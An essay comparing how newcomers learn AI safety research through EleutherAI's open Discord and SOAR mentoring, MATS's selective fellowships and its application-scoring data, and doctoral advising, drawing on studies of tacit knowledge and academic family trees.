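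All but two of the projects explicitly call for Python experience, and most also call for experience with PyTorch, the usual library for building neural networks. One of the astronomy projects requires people who can write and debug research code outside a notebook. EleutherAI lists experienced programmers first among the people who should apply, and its invitation to people with little research experience is mostly meant for those who can already code.

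### Narrowing a question for a beginner

Gonçalo Paulo's project on random seeds shows how much of a project a mentor can define in advance. A beginner who has read about sparse autoencoders might reasonably ask whether the features these autoencoders find are really in the model, but that question doesn't suggest a first experiment. Paulo instead asked his participants to find out why a later study's results differed from the 42% overlap in features that he and Belrose had found between seeds.

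He also set the order of the work, which would start with training several autoencoders on Pythia 160M and measuring the overlap as the original paper did. They would know roughly what overlap to expect, so if they got 5% or 95%, they would probably look for a bug before announcing a discovery.

Then they would try measures other than comparing directions. For example, they could check whether two features are active on the same text. If one feature is active on 100 tokens and another on 80, with 60 tokens in common, they are active on 120 tokens between them, so a simple overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. Two features could score well on this and still point in rather different directions.

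Paulo also suggests CKA and SVCCA, which compare whole sets of activations instead of matching features one at a time. For CKA, the researcher records each autoencoder's feature strengths in a table, X or Y, with one row per token, and subtracts each column's average. The simplest version is then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry, adding them up and taking the square root. The score is 1 if tokens that look alike to one autoencoder look alike to the other to the same degree, even when no single feature in one matches a feature in the other. Two autoencoders that divide up the same information differently could therefore get a low score feature by feature and a high one on CKA. Two studies could report very different numbers and both be correct.

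The participants would then move on to other models and, if they had time, other kinds of autoencoder. They would finish with a blog post, which seems realistic for one or two people in five weeks.

They would still have to make some judgments, such as what it means if the measures disagree. But Paulo had already decided that the question was worth five weeks, picked a model small enough to experiment on quickly, and said which parts they could leave out. He had also done the original experiments, so he was well placed to spot mistakes. The drawback is that they would be testing his own result, and a beginner might find it awkward to tell him it was wrong.

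Other mentors planned for the possibility that a project would fail. Avyukth Nilajagi's project was about inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model for a bad behaviour during training so that it is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. The project aimed to predict which prompts would work without training a model on each one. If the prediction method proved unreliable, the team would write up the negative result. Beginners who work alone often don't know whether a failed idea is worth writing about, but this mentor told the team before they started that it would be.

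### What happened to the participants

The organisers expected about 100 applications in 2025 and got more than 500 in two weeks. They accepted 142 people after what EleutherAI calls a "somewhat chaotic review process". Two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants, or 70%, were still active at the end. That is good retention for unpaid volunteers on an event with no budget, and EleutherAI expected a lower figure in 2026.

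Some participants kept working for months afterwards, and conference workshops accepted at least four papers from the 2025 projects. Most of the participants involved had never published before. The papers are about continuing piano music, compressing audio for language models, reducing made-up answers, and vision models' trouble with spatial relations. They have 27 authors, probably including some mentors, so at most about a fifth of the people accepted into the programme had co-written one by May 2026. Other teams produced a Python package or a website, and a few more papers were under review.

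EleutherAI lists three workshop papers from 2026 so far. Two are about astronomy, and Nilajagi is first author of the third, which came from his project on inoculation prompts. None came from Paulo's seed project, but he had only planned a blog post for it.

The organisers also published testimonials from five participants in the 2025 programme. All five are positive, which is unsurprising because the organisers chose them. The most revealing is by Charles R. W., a physicist who joined MATS soon afterwards. He thought SOAR had made him look like an aspiring AI researcher with a lot of mathematics instead of a "physicist bandwagoning to AI", so he valued it at least partly as a credential. Eryawan P. Y. comes closer to describing research taste. He writes that mentors pushed him to design experiments systematically and to know when to ask the right questions.

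Ayesha I., who worked on the same project as Eryawan, says that SOAR helped her get her foot in the door. She is presumably Ayesha Imran, the first author of the paper on made-up answers. The project originally aimed to reduce made-up answers by improving prompts, but the paper uses patterns inside the model to decide how to handle a question. Somebody evidently changed the plan along the way, but neither testimonial covers who suggested the change or why. EleutherAI has published nothing from the 43 people who dropped out.

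### A concession about beginners

EleutherAI says SOAR reflects its belief that anyone should be able to join and contribute to a research project. Its server fits that description better than SOAR does, since the programme rejected about seven in ten applicants in its first year. SOAR might have accepted more of them if it had had more mentors, who were also in short supply on Levoso's server.

SOAR looks like an admission that open channels aren't enough for most beginners. After the server had been open for five years, its members still thought newcomers had no proper way in. EleutherAI now describes its community work as training aspiring researchers to become independent ones, which is a much bigger promise than letting people listen.

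The concession applies less to people like Hallahan, who went from lurking to research without a programme. SOAR also depends on the open server, where the idea started and the teams still meet. Participants can continue there after the five weeks.

Nobody has measured how much the mentoring adds. The organisers picked the applicants who seemed most able to contribute, and some of them would probably have done well in the ordinary channels. EleutherAI could find out more by checking how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected joined a project on the server anyway.

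## MATS, a selective mentoring programme

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) also gives newcomers a mentor, but it pays them to do research full time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. It began in late 2021 and, according to MATS, has 631 alumni, including Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper. It now takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026).

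Applicants don't need a degree. Under the rules in MATS's *Summer 2026*, they only have to be 18 by the start date and don't need prior experience in AI safety. But in a post for people thinking of applying, MATS (2026) described its ideal applicant as someone who had already done technical research, "generally at a postgraduate level". It rejects about 19 of every 20 applicants. MATS promises a mentor to everyone it accepts, which EleutherAI's server, open to anyone, does not.

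### From application to mentor

According to MATS, applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 described their background, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to run experiments on AI systems then took one or two more tests, of research taste and technical skill. People who passed could apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors often interviewed applicants or set them work tests, then ranked the ones they wanted. Applicants also ranked the streams, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

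Some mentors take longer to choose participants. MATS reported that in winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda gave 30 people about a month of remote training, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He then chose ten of them, mainly based on their work in the sprint. This takes a lot of everyone's time, but it lets a mentor see how people behave when an experiment fails, which is hard to learn from an application form.

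### Money, mentors and research managers

MATS fellows in the January cohort will get $6,400 a month, free housing and meals, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Many of EleutherAI's early volunteers, by contrast, had to fit research around a job.

Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours of contact with mentors a week. That is 24 hours out of about 480 hours of work over 12 weeks, so fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. But MATS had selected those peers carefully, and they shared an office and often a house, so the survey isn't much evidence about peers on an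 open server.

Fellows also work with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks their projects. MATS tried the role in autumn 2023 with people working under Ethan Perez. Every week a staff member asked each of them how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez, who then got a summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. The following winter, the median fellow thought research management had helped them get 10% more done. On a Discord server, people usually don't notice that a volunteer is stuck unless the volunteer says so in public.

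When the main programme ends, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. MATS accepts more than 80% of applicants, based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. It expects those it accepts to work largely on their own. The extension may matter more for developing research taste than the first 12 weeks, because it gives fellows time to find out whether their project was worth choosing, which participants in SOAR's five-week programme rarely had.

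### Who wrote the selection analysis?

In May 2026, MATS (2026) compared applications from five cohorts with what happened to the applicants. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's main website, but MATS staff, or somebody working for them, almost certainly wrote it. It uses application records and mentors' private evaluations, and its stated purpose was to improve selection for autumn 2026. *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* also credits someone called Sanyu with labelling the referees, and the person who runs MATS's applications has the same first name, according to the staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*.

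The writer also mentions saving notes to "project memory", which suggests an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The summaries don't always match the tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes applicants as gradually becoming less credentialed, but in its table the share with doctoral-level education rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, while the share with a bachelor's falls from 44% to 35%. The figures for the fifth cohort add up to only 75%, so they can't resolve the discrepancy.

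According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Of these, 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them, and 126 (5.7% of applicants) received offers. A typical cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which implies an admission rate of about 5.5%. In winter 2023–24, MATS took 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%.

### How a language model scored the applicants

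MATS forbids applicants to write their applications with a language model, but it used one to score them. For people who wanted to do experiments, the formula was

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

where R is research skills, T is technical skills and S is soft skills. Half of T came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS multiplied R by 0.85 if the applicant's research was in a field adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

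Suppose each part is scored out of 5, and a biologist gets 4 for research in a distant field. The 4 becomes 2.4, which takes 0.8 off the total. The biologist would need about 2.3 extra points for technical skills to make up for it. A web developer gains little from software engineering skills, because they count for only about a tenth of the total (0.35 × 0.30).

The formula doesn't include a degree, but people often get their research experience while studying for one. Applicants can also get that experience by working on a public Discord project. MATS advises applicants that blog posts and open-source work can help show mentors what they can do.

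### Getting in and doing well

At the end of the programme, mentors rate their fellows' specialist skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict the average of these ratings from level of education, a coding test and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things such as publications and independence. These explained 8% of the variation among 57 fellows in the first cohort examined, 34% among 67 in the second and 26% among 55 in the third. In a group of 57, a handful of useless predictors would explain about 8% by chance. Nothing in the applications, including degrees, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

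Degrees and coding skill may still matter, because MATS had already selected these people. Those with no doctorate or a poor coding score presumably got in by being impressive in some other way, which can hide the advantage of having a doctorate or coding well. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people MATS accepted also had perfect scores on the coding test, so it couldn't distinguish between those people.

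MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the coding test, and its *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers references. The AUC in the first row is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

| Evidence in the application | Selection | Mentors' later ratings |
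|---|---|---|
| Coding test | AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 | Correlations of −0.18 to 0.02 |
| Referee at an AI safety organisation | Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with one, 7.2% of the rest | 7.65 out of 10 with one, 7.31 without |
| Referee in academic machine learning | Mentors ranked 11.3% with one, 7.1% of the rest | 7.18 with one, 7.67 without |

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely to be on a mentor's list. In the previous cohort, the only one with data on both referees and ratings, fellows with such a referee got slightly better ratings, but this added no information beyond the reviewers' scores. Fellows with an academic referee did slightly worse than the others. The groups had between 32 and 54 people, so neither difference means much. Still, someone who learned on a Discord server may know nobody at a safety organisation, and that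 could hurt their chances of getting in more than their work.

In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for publication record contributed more than anything else to predictions of later publications for the last two cohorts studied. Only 13 of the 87 fellows in the later cohort had published anything since the programme.

MATS has also tried to measure research taste directly. Its *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which 393 applicants for summer 2026 judged an imaginary research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the formula scores, so the test measured something the formula missed. It isn't clear that this was taste. Mentors apparently saw the grades before ranking applicants,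 and nobody has yet checked the scores against how fellows did. The 24 applicants MATS caught misusing AI averaged 64.2, about the same as the top group's 64.4.

Mentors' ratings are a rough measure of success. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression of a fellow and base every score on it. None of the ratings is specifically about choosing problems.

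### What the alumni surveys can't settle

The 2024 survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%. So people without doctorates get in and finish, but MATS didn't report whether they did as well afterwards as those with doctorates.

In that survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. These respondents were about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The share among all alumni would be 36% if no non-respondents were doing such work and 90% if all of them were.

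MATS reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the essay *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises MATS for combining it with "probably" and for having no comparison group. The essay also calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes it examined.

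A second survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS gives no response rate and warns that the results favour successful and engaged people. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS advises people who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal" to think twice about applying. But its job advertisement lists credentials among the ways it helps the field, and the alumni's answers seem to support that.

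In winter 2023–24 MATS asked its fellows what they would have done without the programme. Fifteen of the 63 (about 24%) might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% might have done it with one. Others would have worked at a technology company or taken classes. The 15 are probably the most like people who learn on Discord servers, and for them MATS replaced another way of doing research. Without it, they might have written much the same papers a few months later or spent the winter on a bad idea.

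Fellows in that cohort thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of 10, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. People with little taste aren't well placed to judge how much they have gained. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much of the gain came from MATS, since a winter of full-time research would probably have improved their taste somewhat anyway.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

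MATS chooses people who already look likely to succeed, so their success doesn't measure how much it taught them. Comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out would be fairer than comparing participants with everyone rejected, because the two borderline groups should be about equally good.

This wouldn't work at the cut-off on the language model's score, because mentors hardly ever rank the applicants just above it, so being on one side or the other barely changes anyone's chance of attending. The line between an offer and the waiting list, where MATS put 63 people in summer 2026, is more promising. Researchers could compare the last people on each mentor's list to get offers with the first to miss out, since whether they got an offer would depend partly on how many places the mentor had.

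They would then follow both groups for two or three years, using public records of jobs and papers instead of surveys. To test research taste, they could ask everyone to propose a new project and have experts judge the proposals without knowing who had attended MATS.

Some people just below the line would get in later, and some just above would decline, so the researchers would have to allow for this:

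effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the shares of people above and below the line who succeed, such as by publishing a paper, and A₁ and A₀ are the shares who attend MATS. Suppose 60% of those above the line publish and 45% of those below it do, while 90% of those above attend and 10% of those below do. The effect of attending is then 0.15 / 0.8, or about 19 percentage points. A study would need about 170 people on each side of the line to have a good chance of detecting the 15-point difference in publishing. With waiting lists like the one in summer 2026, that would take about three cohorts, or one year at MATS's current pace.

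Repeat applications would complicate the comparison. About 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so many of the people who missed out would try again. Others would join a different programme, and the comparison would then measure MATS against the next best option, not against having no mentor. The results would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest might gain less, because they would have done well anyway, or more, because they could make better use of a mentor's time. But MATS already has most of the records it would need.

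### Working on the mentor's agenda

Fellows choose their projects from a range that other people have already narrowed. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, the advisors help pick mentors, and the mentors pick fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 fellows. Twelve advisors rated the applicants. MATS accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, added some with lower ratings for variety, and decided how many fellows each would get. Applicants who worked on interpretability were less likely to become mentors than those who worked on evaluations or on controlling AI systems. A year earlier, 52% of fellows' final presentations had been about interpretability, and MATS had decided this was too many.

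How much choice fellows have over their project varies by stream. In summer 2026, one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks told applicants that it would assign the project direction and leave them "significant tactical freedom". Another began with a session run by Anthropic where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows could also pitch their own. They had about a week to try projects before giving their preferences, and whoever had pitched a project became its main mentor. That week is good practice in research taste, because fellows have to decide quickly which ideas are worth three months of work.

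Arthur Conmy, another mentor, told applicants that it was somewhat easier to steer their projects than to teach them to work fast from scratch. This makes sense if the goal is to finish a paper in a summer. But a fellow whose mentor steers well may produce excellent research without learning to steer, and readers couldn't tell from a list of publications whether the fellow had learned.

Mentors have reasons to keep fellows close to their agendas. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said that taking on another fellow would leave them less time for their own projects, so they would naturally prefer work that helped with those. Fellows who want an extension also have a reason to stay close to the mentor's agenda, because they need the mentor's endorsement.

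This probably works well for a first project, because the mentor knows the agenda well enough to spot a bad experiment early, and most beginners would choose worse problems by themselves. It works less well for someone with an unusual idea that no mentor shares. On a Discord server, that person would only have to interest a few volunteers, though they would be less likely to notice if the idea was bad.

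The programme is also large enough to affect what the whole field works on. In 2024 MATS had about 60 fellows at a time, while the field had only about 500 technical researchers, so MATS worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind might unintentionally steer AI safety research. The field has grown since then, but MATS now trains about 300 fellows a year.

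## What doctoral advisors pass on to their students

Most MATS fellows have a mentor for about three months, while a doctoral student has an advisor for several years, long enough for both to find out whether a project was worth choosing. Some students later train students of their own, forming advisor lineages in which each researcher trained the next. According to *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, a 2026 article about the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, Nobel laureates have unusually many other laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants.

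Great advisors may teach their students something that nobody can get from reading. If so, a person who learned research on a Discord server might never pick it up. Or great advisors may just attract students who would have done well anyway.

### Skills that people can't write down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, made the classic argument that some knowledge passes only by example. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, argued that scientists have no rules for finding a good idea to start an inquiry with, which is also where research taste begins. He called knowledge that people use but can't state tacit. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. To correct a tilt, the rider has to steer along a curve of radius

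r ∝ v²/α

where v is the speed and α is the angle of the tilt. At twice the speed, the curve should be four times as wide. Learning this formula doesn't help anyone stay upright, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi as saying that an apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". But Polanyi also thought that pupils have to discover what is left unspoken by their own effort. Medical students struggle for weeks to make out the shapes in a chest X-ray, even with a teacher.

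In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Harry Collins describes studying how information passes between scientists by following physicists in the early 1970s as they tried to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. The journals contained very good instructions, yet nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that had a working one. People who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame, close to the electrode, and copied the arrangement.

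*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a slower case. Physicists hoped to use sapphire for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors, so they wanted to know how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They measure this as Q, a number that is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million.

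In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't get a high reading on either visit. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks and tried 20 ways of hanging it, but their readings reached only about 20 million. Chekhov checked his notebooks and told them that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. The group still trusted him because they had watched him work. In June 1999 he came back with another piece, and after a week they measured more than 100 million.

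The group's leader said they had mostly learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. Judging when to stop is a small piece of research taste, and they learned it by watching. They also learned that he saved time by pumping out less air before trial runs. The crystal hung from a greased thread, and according to an editorial in Nature, one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

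These cases show that contact with a successful researcher can matter a great deal. They are weaker evidence about what doctoral advisors pass on to their students, because the Glasgow physicists were already researchers and learned from another laboratory in about three weeks of visits.

Both experiments also had a fairly clear test of success. A working TEA laser, for example, could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins later studied gravitational-wave detectors, he found that physicists couldn't agree on whether a working detector should be detecting anything yet. Choosing a research problem is more like judging those detectors. If an advisor's former students all choose problems the way the advisor did, they may have learned good judgement or only learned to agree.

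### Is a chat archive more like a paper or a visit?

EleutherAI's Discord channels hold years of records of people debugging models in public. These records offer much more than a paper does, and Collins's list of what visitors learn helps show how much.

Visitors to a lab learn tricks that their hosts kept secret or that a journal had no room for. A chat archive has room for these, and people also post their failures there. Visitors also see things that somebody has to point at. Pointing is easier in machine learning than in laser physics because plots and code are already digital.

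Visitors copy some details that nobody realises are important, and code can preserve such details too. The TEA laser's circuit diagram left out the length of the wire, but a training program has to include every setting, even one that nobody has thought about. GPT-NeoX-20B's code contained an extra normalisation that its developers hadn't intended, and anyone who ran the code would have reproduced it.

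An archive is less useful when the expert doesn't know what the beginner needs to hear and the beginner doesn't know what to ask. In Glasgow, Chekhov could watch the others work, suggest a change and let them see the measurement improve. Reading last year's messages is more like reading a detailed paper, because nobody is watching the reader work. If newcomers post their own code and plots in an active channel, an experienced member can do some of what Chekhov did.

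The archive probably also leaves out much of research taste. People rarely post ideas they rejected in five seconds or mention which plot they looked at first. An advisor may not mention these things either, but a student who sits beside the advisor has more chances to notice them.

Lurkers also risk learning to talk well about interpretability while remaining unable to plan an experiment. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a field without taking part in its research, and Physics Today's *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?* presents him as an example, after three decades among gravitational-wave physicists.

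Collins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *The Face-to-Face Principle*, go further and argue that all human communication either happens face to face or depends on earlier communication that did. They call video calls "imitation face to face". They accept that people sometimes do sound work entirely at a distance. They say their claim is about what a whole society needs in the long run, and they can't yet demonstrate it. EleutherAI's volunteers did much of their work in writing, so the group looks like one of the exceptions. It isn't a clean test, though, because many of them had learned to program or do research elsewhere first.

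One of Collins's later books is more encouraging for people without an advisor. In it, Collins locates an important kind of tacit knowledge in communities rather than individuals, according to Taber's (2013) review, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. If so, a newcomer would need to spend time among people who do the work, but not necessarily with one master.

### What academic family trees show

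Researchers have tried to measure what advisors pass on by studying large academic family trees. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Nunes Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, concentrating on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and measured each one's success by how many students they went on to train. This is an odd measure, but mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more than others.

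They compared the real tree with random versions, in which they shuffled who had trained whom but kept everyone's graduation year and number of students. If advisors had no influence on how many students their own students trained, the real tree should have looked like the shuffled ones.

The data on mathematicians didn't show talent passing neatly from advisor to student. Mathematicians whose advisors had trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When an advisor had trained at least ten, students from the first third of the advisor's career went on to train 29% more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

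Advisors presumably don't lose their skill with age. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy advisors may devote less to each student later in their careers, or that ambitious students may look for advisors whose careers are still rising. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

In biomedicine, many researchers have two main mentors, one for the doctorate and another for the temporary postdoctoral job that often follows. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 people who had both, most of them in neuroscience. They counted people as having continued in academic research only if they had trained at least one other researcher, and about 60% had not.

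Researchers estimated how similar two people's work was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers the two had written together. Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors' work differed and their own resembled both. A neuroscientist who learned electrical recording from one mentor and statistics from another, and then used both, would fit this pattern.

The mentors' own records also mattered, though modestly. Each additional person the postdoctoral mentor had trained per decade was associated with 8.9% higher odds of continuing, so a 40% chance would become about 42%. The graduate mentor had less influence.

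Liénard and colleagues checked whether trainees had succeeded just by moving to a more prolific mentor or a busier subfield, and found no evidence for either. But they had no measure of how able the trainees were to begin with. Someone who can combine two distant fields may have been exceptional before meeting either mentor. They also relied on a volunteer-run database that over-represents Americans.

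Combining fields may be riskier than their result suggests. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Students with mentors from different specialities were more likely to later train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none.

### Did they teach better or choose better?

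Able students look for able advisors, and good advisors can be selective. As with MATS, researchers therefore have trouble separating the effect of the teaching from the effect of selection.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi used data on nearly 40,000 scientists to match advisors who would later win a prize with advisors who had similar records at the time but never won one. They then compared the two groups' students. Since the prize came later, its prestige couldn't have attracted the students. The researchers reasoned that the future winners had a hidden skill, an ability to produce and present celebrated research, which their students could learn by working with them.

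*Mentorship, memory, and honor* summarises the main result, which is that students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi also found that students did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. These students had evidently learned something useful outside the mentor's subject, perhaps research taste. But very able students are also more likely to leave the mentor's subject.

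Students may have recognised the hidden skill when they chose their advisors. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* cites the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Most had chosen their mentors carefully, and many had worked under another laureate, usually before either had won. A brilliant student might recognise an exceptional scientist years before a prize committee does, and matching on published records can't correct for that. An advisor who has since won a prize may also be well placed to nominate former students for one.

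Waldinger found a case in which teachers changed for reasons unrelated to their students. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university professors. By the end of 1934 about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and Berlin five of 13, while many other departments lost none.

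In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used records of 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured how each department changed over time, then compared those changes between departments. Suppose the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal fell from 35% to 20% in departments where eminent professors were dismissed, and from 20% to 17% in departments where nobody was. The dismissals would then account for 12 of the 15 points. Waldinger related such changes to the drop in the faculty's average quality, which he measured by citations to work published before the dismissals.

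| Outcome | Average for all students | With faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points higher |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points higher |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points higher |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

These effects are large, and the students' original choice of a good department can't easily explain them. Waldinger has to assume that the two kinds of department would otherwise have followed the same trend, but he checked this in several ways. His results also held when he left out Jewish students, whom the regime persecuted directly.

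He measured the quality of whole departments, though, not individual advisors. A student in Göttingen lost lectures, contacts, people who could write recommendations and perhaps a supervisor. Times Higher Education reported that the students hurt most were those whose own supervisors had been highly cited, which suggests that losing supervision caused a good part of the harm. Even so, the study can't separate the damage to the students' judgement from the damage to their prospects.

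In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local faculty didn't affect how productive professors were. Professors depended more on good co-authors, who could be anywhere. He concluded that the department matters most to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. An open Discord server can help a newcomer start building one, so it might partly make up for a weak department, but his study doesn't test this effect.

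Comparing teachers within a single course also reduces the matching problem. *Are good researchers also good teachers?*, a Dutch discussion paper, reports that master's students got higher grades when their teacher had a stronger publication record. The students didn't rate those teachers more highly, so their ratings may be a poor guide to teaching quality. However, grades in a taught course are very different from research taste.

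Mentoring in general seems to have smaller effects than the stories about Nobel laureates suggest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* describes a meta-analysis of 166 studies that found a correlation of only 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success. The studies covered many kinds of mentoring, most of them probably much less intensive than doctoral advising.

### Time, money and somebody to vouch for you

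An advisor can help a student's career without improving the student's judgement. *Mentoring Experiences of Aging and Disability Rehabilitation Researchers* says academic mentors provide sponsorship, protection and visibility, as well as coaching and challenging work. Liénard and colleagues note that hiring committees give considerable weight to a mentor's reputation and letters.

A funded doctoral post also gives students time. The students Waldinger studied typically spent about three years on their dissertations, after four or five years of courses. That is long enough to choose a bad problem, realize it, and choose another while someone experienced is still supervising them.

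An advisor also takes responsibility for a particular student. A clinical researcher in *Experiences of the clinical academic pathway*, a small study in Greater Manchester, first met their future supervisor at a fellowship interview. The supervisor turned them down but encouraged them to try elsewhere, and later showed them how to write an application and sell themselves. Members of a Discord server can be just as kind, but none of them has agreed to follow a newcomer's progress for years.

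### The price of depending on one person

The arrangement can also go badly wrong. An advisor may control a student's topic, money and references, so a student who falls out with them can lose all three. *Introduction to effective mentorship for early-career research scientists* mentions biased supervisors and toxic training environments among the problems that under-represented researchers face. Waldinger's evidence also shows how much students suffered when the people they depended on disappeared. By contrast, a volunteer in a Discord community who dislikes a project lead can join another channel the same day.

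Wuestman and colleagues found that doctoral students with several supervisors did better than those with one, though stronger students or richer departments might account for some of the difference.

Students can also inherit bad assumptions. Polanyi thought that apprentices learn a master's hidden rules only by giving themselves up "uncritically to the imitation of another". If neither student nor advisor can state the rules, the student can't easily keep the good ones and drop the rest. In Liénard's data, trainees were less likely to continue in research when their two mentors were close relatives on the academic family tree, perhaps because the mentors had too much in common.

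Discord doesn't prevent this. Riggs, for instance, at first repeated Conjecture's doubtful argument that a feature found by two autoencoders was probably real. But on an open server, a sceptic from another field can at least join the discussion without the advisor's permission.

Access to good advisors is unequal as well. The Manchester researchers mostly found mentors through personal contacts, professional networks or formal programmes, and tended to look for successful people with similar life experiences. Such mentors are harder to find for someone whose background is rare among senior researchers. In interwar Germany, outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to work with a leading mathematician, but this option was only open to those who could move.

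### How much applies to a young field?

Most of this evidence comes from sciences with established university careers, where advisors have trained students for decades. Malmgren's youngest mathematicians graduated in 1960, and Liénard's main model excluded anyone who finished training after 2007 because their careers had had too little time to develop. AI safety researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models only in 2022, so nobody has supervised two generations of students on them.

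The usual measures of success would also work badly here. Hoagy Cunningham went to Anthropic after the sparse autoencoder paper, and a study that counted doctoral and postdoctoral trainees could record him as having left research. Waldinger measured success by citations and professorships, which would miss much of the work people do inside companies.

Findings about an advisor's age are also hard to apply to AI safety, a young field where many mentors are near the start of their careers. Malmgren's results for mathematics favor such mentors, but Liénard and colleagues found that older postdoctoral mentors were slightly better for a trainee's chances of continuing. They suspect that the best kind of mentor depends on the job market.

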